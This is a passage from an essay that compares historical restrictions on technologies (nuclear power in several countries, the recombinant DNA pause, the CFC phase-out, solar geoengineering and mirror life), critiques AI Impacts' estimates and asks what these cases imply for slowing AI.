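The multiplication is correct, but the saving depends on replacing coal. Heninger estimates that this cheaper nuclear power would cost about as much as natural gas, so replacing gas would save almost nothing. Coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity by 2022, so reactors would have had to replace all of it to produce the saving. His low estimate for nuclear power also draws on figures from Jack Devanney, an engineer who has promoted his own reactor design. The investment bank Lazard estimated that electricity from new American reactors costs $129–198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $65–159 for coal.

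Heninger also estimates that replacing coal would avoid 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. He uses a rate of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours), which was about right twenty years ago. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues used records from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to estimate how many people were killed by particles from coal plants. Their estimate for 1999 to 2007 was about 43,000 deaths a year, or about 22 per terawatt-hour. By 2020 pollution controls and plant closures had reduced the toll to about 1,600, or 2 per terawatt-hour. At that rate, replacing coal would save fewer than 2,000 lives a year.

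It is also unclear how much of the rise in construction costs regulation caused. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was probably needed to satisfy regulators, so regulation probably caused part of these expenses. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

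For Germany, Heninger relies on an early version of a study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, who estimated that the nuclear phase-out caused 1,100 extra deaths a year because coal plants ran more. In 2019 they estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year, which they lowered to €3–8 billion in the version published in 2022. Even €3 billion is many times the $0.2 billion that Heninger gives as the benefit of avoiding accidents and waste.

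Heninger's figure for Italy is the weakest. The government that wanted new reactors in 2008 claimed that giving up nuclear power had cost over €50 billion, and it had an obvious motive to choose a large number. Heninger converts this to €1.8 billion a year, but spreading it over the 21 years since the referendum gives €2.4 billion a year.

Germany lost a great deal by closing working reactors. American losses were probably much smaller than AI Impacts suggests, at least in recent years, and nobody chose them the way German politicians chose to close reactors.

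### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody outside the laboratory had yet benefited from it, and no law dealt with it specifically. In July 1974 eleven leading researchers, including some of the technique's inventors, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

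The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments estimated to be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

Scientists often remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, but the historian Luis Campos gives a less flattering account in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides, few people discussed who would be affected, and the participants got down to writing guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability for leaks.

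Politicians soon joined scientists in deciding whether to restrict recombinant DNA research. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It allowed them the following year, after a panel of residents recommended extra precautions. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research in 1977, but researchers lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH funding, though companies generally followed them.

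The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from January 1979, and within a few years most experiments were exempt. One reason was that no accident had occurred, and specialists who met in 1977 had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Commercial interest was also growing. In August 1978 the company Genentech and its academic partners produced human insulin in bacteria, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

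The timing fits either explanation. The new evidence would have justified looser rules even if nobody had been making money, but the prospect of new drugs also gave firms, universities and patients a reason to want looser rules. Either way, scientists were clearly most willing to pause before anyone had a product to sell.

### How CFCs disappeared despite their benefits

From about 1930, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam and to clean electronics, so by the 1970s nearly every household in rich countries had benefited from them for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. No one could avoid the loss of the ozone layer just by giving up spray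 cans themselves.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Developing countries got extra time and money to comply. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible example of a technology people gave up despite strong incentives, but the group has not investigated the case.

Historians have credited the treaty to the ozone hole, to substitutes and to the interests of producers. Each was in a different state at each step:

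| Step | Evidence of harm | Substitutes | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978: the United States bans most CFC spray cans | Theory and laboratory measurements | Cheap ones for spray cans | Opposed |
| 1987: governments agree to halve production | Ozone hole known, cause unproven | In development for refrigeration | Du Pont accepted international limits; European firms resisted |
| 1990: governments agree to end production | Scientists had tied the hole to CFCs | Close to sale | Du Pont had promised to stop |

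British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, seven years after the American ban on CFC spray cans, so it cannot have prompted the first restrictions. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that negotiators in 1987 deliberately ignored the hole because nobody had yet proved what caused it. The hole may still have worried the politicians instructing them. It mattered more in the decision to phase out CFCs completely, because by 1990 scientists had measured chlorine from CFCs destroying the ozone.

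Regulation helped bring about the substitutes that made the phase-out affordable. Du Pont, the largest producer, cut back its search for them around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

Producers' interests help explain why resistance to limits on CFCs collapsed. CFCs brought in only about 2% of Du Pont's revenue, and a worldwide limit would force its competitors to switch too and open a market for more expensive chemicals. But Du Pont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the treaty and just after a major scientific review. If it had planned all along to profit from a ban, it would probably have acted sooner.

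The US government estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had little reason to wait for its rivals, unlike a country considering a slowdown in AI.

Governments phased out CFCs despite decades of benefits, so past benefits do not always prevent restriction. They may still make people want to keep the service a technology provides, even if they give up the technology. In the earlier example of loss aversion, a person kept a technology with a benefit of 60 and a harm of 50 because losing the benefit counted double. If a substitute supplies 55 of the 60, she loses only 5, which counts as 10. This is less than the harm of 50, so she supports the ban. Households kept their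 refrigerators after the CFC phase-out, and Germans and Italians kept their electricity when their reactors closed, though not always from cleaner plants.

### Solar geoengineering before anyone has used it

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It has no past users to defend it. For a long time most climate scientists avoided the subject because they feared it would weaken efforts to cut emissions, as the researcher Jessica Wan explains in O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026).

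In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published an essay in favour of research on climate engineering. AI Impacts cites a count showing that papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years of a prominent scientist breaking the taboo. Outdoor experiments fared much worse. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. They called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment that sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier.

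No binding international rule forced these decisions. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention called for a halt to geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, but the halt is not binding and exempts small experiments. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) nevertheless concludes that the precautionary principle in international law favours non-use.

Geoengineering research is now going ahead despite opposition. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes a £56.8 million British public programme on cooling the climate, including some money for outdoor experiments. Investors put $60 million into Stardust, a geoengineering company, in 2025. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met in Iceland. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly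 see the technology as a source of strategic advantage.

Formal bans have spread at the same time. Tennessee passed one in 2024 and Florida in 2025, partly in response to the false belief that aircraft already spray the population with chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against both state bans and a federal one.

Geoengineering fits the claim that a technology without beneficiaries is easy to stop. A small group of objectors could end an experiment because no customer or worker lost anything they already had. The claim also fits the recent weakening of resistance to research, which came as investors and governments began to see something to gain. But worsening climate change could have caused both the new interest and the new money. AI Impacts also notes that geoengineering would take effect within months or years and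 that the harm from warming is not yet very great, so waiting to deploy it has done fairly little harm. This explains the lack of deployment better than it explains the long lack of experiments.

### Mirror life before anyone can make it

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants undetected. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

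Scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in 1992, but it had almost no effect. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, who took part, told Ornes that "everybody thought this was cool" and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells that year.

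Outside money helped change scientists' minds about mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 he took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Neither Relman nor the specialists he then consulted could reassure Esvelt. A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

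In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published their conclusion in *Science*. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves. Several responses followed:

- Funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said they would not pay for research aimed at a mirror organism.
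- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- In February 2026 the World Health Organization issued WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), which describes the possible harm as catastrophic and the foreseeable benefits as few.
- A policy brief published by United Nations University called for a global forum to agree on "red lines".

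None of this is binding, and no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium by February 2026. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The signatories do not believe anyone is trying to make mirror bacteria.

It helped that few people had anything to lose from restricting mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists could probably make enough of them without mirror bacteria, according to WHO. As with CFCs, a substitute would supply most of the benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear technology, which offered states a strategic advantage and whose explosions seemed at first to have civilian uses.

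The dispute over mirror ribosomes suggests that scientists are more willing to give up research when it has little practical use. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and making a mirror version would bring scientists much closer to making a mirror organism. Kate Adamala, who once worked towards mirror cells, wants research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, replies that mirror ribosomes could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. Scientists agree fairly readily to give up mirror organisms, which have little use, but disagree about the ribosome, which might be useful. The ribosome is also less dangerous on its own, so a difference in risk could explain part of the disagreement.

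Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete poorly and not survive well. Others point out that some sugars called glycans occur naturally in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems recognise both. Researchers could test parts of the question by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making a mirror organism.

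The agreement has also not yet faced a hard test. Mirror life could be 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), so scientists give up little by promising not to create it. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, briefly postponed experiments that they could have run that month.

### Norms, scientists and accidents

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts drew several lessons from Heninger's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials. One is that social norms can stop people from pursuing a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. In his example, an oil executive who paid to dim the sun to protect his business would sound like a film villain. Norms restrained geoengineering for years with little help from law. But they work mainly on people who need the approval of colleagues, funders or neighbours. A company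 with private investors depends less on that approval, and a government acting in secret hardly depends on it at all. The Soviet Union, for example, kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them.

Korzekwa also thinks scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. The 1974 pause and the warning about mirror life fit this view, since the people who raised the alarm were among the few who could have done the work. Molina and Rowland had no such power over CFCs, which large companies already controlled, and they waited 13 years for a treaty. Scientists may also lose influence once states take an interest. In two ARIA-funded studies on climate cooling, political rivalry and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations, and participants often overlooked scientific experts.

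Korzekwa is unsure whether disasters change the course of a technology or merely give its opponents something memorable to cite. The five cases suggest that an accident is neither necessary nor sufficient for restriction. Scientists restricted recombinant DNA and mirror life without one, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Chernobyl and Fukushima did not make France give up nuclear power, but they had large effects in Italy and Germany, where opponents had a referendum or a phase-out plan ready. Accidents therefore seem to matter most where somebody can quickly turn alarm into a decision.

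### Who could have captured the value

Korzekwa's main doubt about the project is that a technology may benefit society without giving any particular person or company much incentive to pursue it. A utility that replaces coal with nuclear power may save hundreds of lives, but it cannot charge the people it saves. Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing its Covid vaccine a month earlier. If nobody could have profited from the benefit, its size is weak evidence of how strong the restriction was.

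This objection is strong for nuclear power in the United States, where much of the forgone benefit was cleaner air, but it is weaker for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, a country that received just over 1% of the gains would benefit on net if it paid the whole cost. Several large, hot countries would probably gain that much, yet none has tried it. They may expect retaliation, or blame for every later flood and drought, or they may not believe the estimates. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate.

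Who can capture a technology's benefits seems to predict the outcome better than the total size of those benefits does. Firms and universities could profit from recombinant DNA, and the rules on it loosened within a few years. Du Pont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and it stopped fighting the phase-out. Much of the benefit of nuclear power went to people who did not know they were benefiting, and reactors had too few defenders in Italy and Germany. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to restrict.

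### How few the cases are

Five cases are too few to establish any of this. Even if each of the six questions had only two possible answers, there would be 64 combinations, so many different theories could fit all five cases. The four national histories of nuclear power are not independent, because the same accidents and reactor suppliers affected several countries.

The cases are also far from a random sample. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that the group looked for technologies people had resisted, by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, and then picked promising ones. The group had investigated only three by late 2023. The other cases compared here are CFCs, recombinant DNA and mirror life, which are all well known because somebody restricted them or tried to. A fair test would include technologies that alarmed people and spread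 anyway, as cars did. Heninger accepts that governments do not ban or stifle most technologies, and that successful bans take a concerted effort.

Even so, a single counterexample can refute a general rule. Countries restricted CFCs despite their past benefits, so such benefits don't always protect a technology. France kept nuclear power while Italy gave it up, which shows that a technology's own traits alone don't determine whether it is restricted. The table lists all five cases, with nuclear power divided by country.

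| Case | Benefits already received | Existing rules | Who seemed in control | Trigger | Who decided | What they restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France (1974) | Little electricity yet | State licensing | State engineers | Oil crisis | Prime minister | Nothing; France built reactors |
| Nuclear power, United States (1970s) | Some electricity | Federal licensing | Regulator and utilities | No single event | Regulator and utilities | New plants, through rising costs |
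| Nuclear power, Italy (1987, 2011) | About 5% of electricity in 1986 | State licensing | State utility | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Voters, then governments | All plants, until the law of 2026 |
| Nuclear power, Germany (2011) | About 22% of electricity | Licensing and a delayed phase-out | Regulators and utilities | Fukushima | Chancellor and parliament | All plants, by 2023 |
| Recombinant DNA (1974–76) | None outside laboratories | None specific to it | Scientists | Scientists' own warning | Scientists, then the NIH | Some experiments; rules later loosened |
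| CFCs (1978–90) | Decades of use in most homes in rich countries | Bans on spray cans in a few countries | Producers | Ozone research, then the ozone hole | Governments, by treaty | Nearly all production worldwide |
| Solar geoengineering (to 2026) | None | Non-binding UN decision, some state bans | Nobody | Plans for outdoor tests | Universities, local councils, some states | Several outdoor tests; all use in some places |
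| Mirror life (2024–26) | None | General laboratory safety rules | Scientists and funders | Scientists' risk assessment | Scientists and funders | Creation of mirror organisms, voluntarily |
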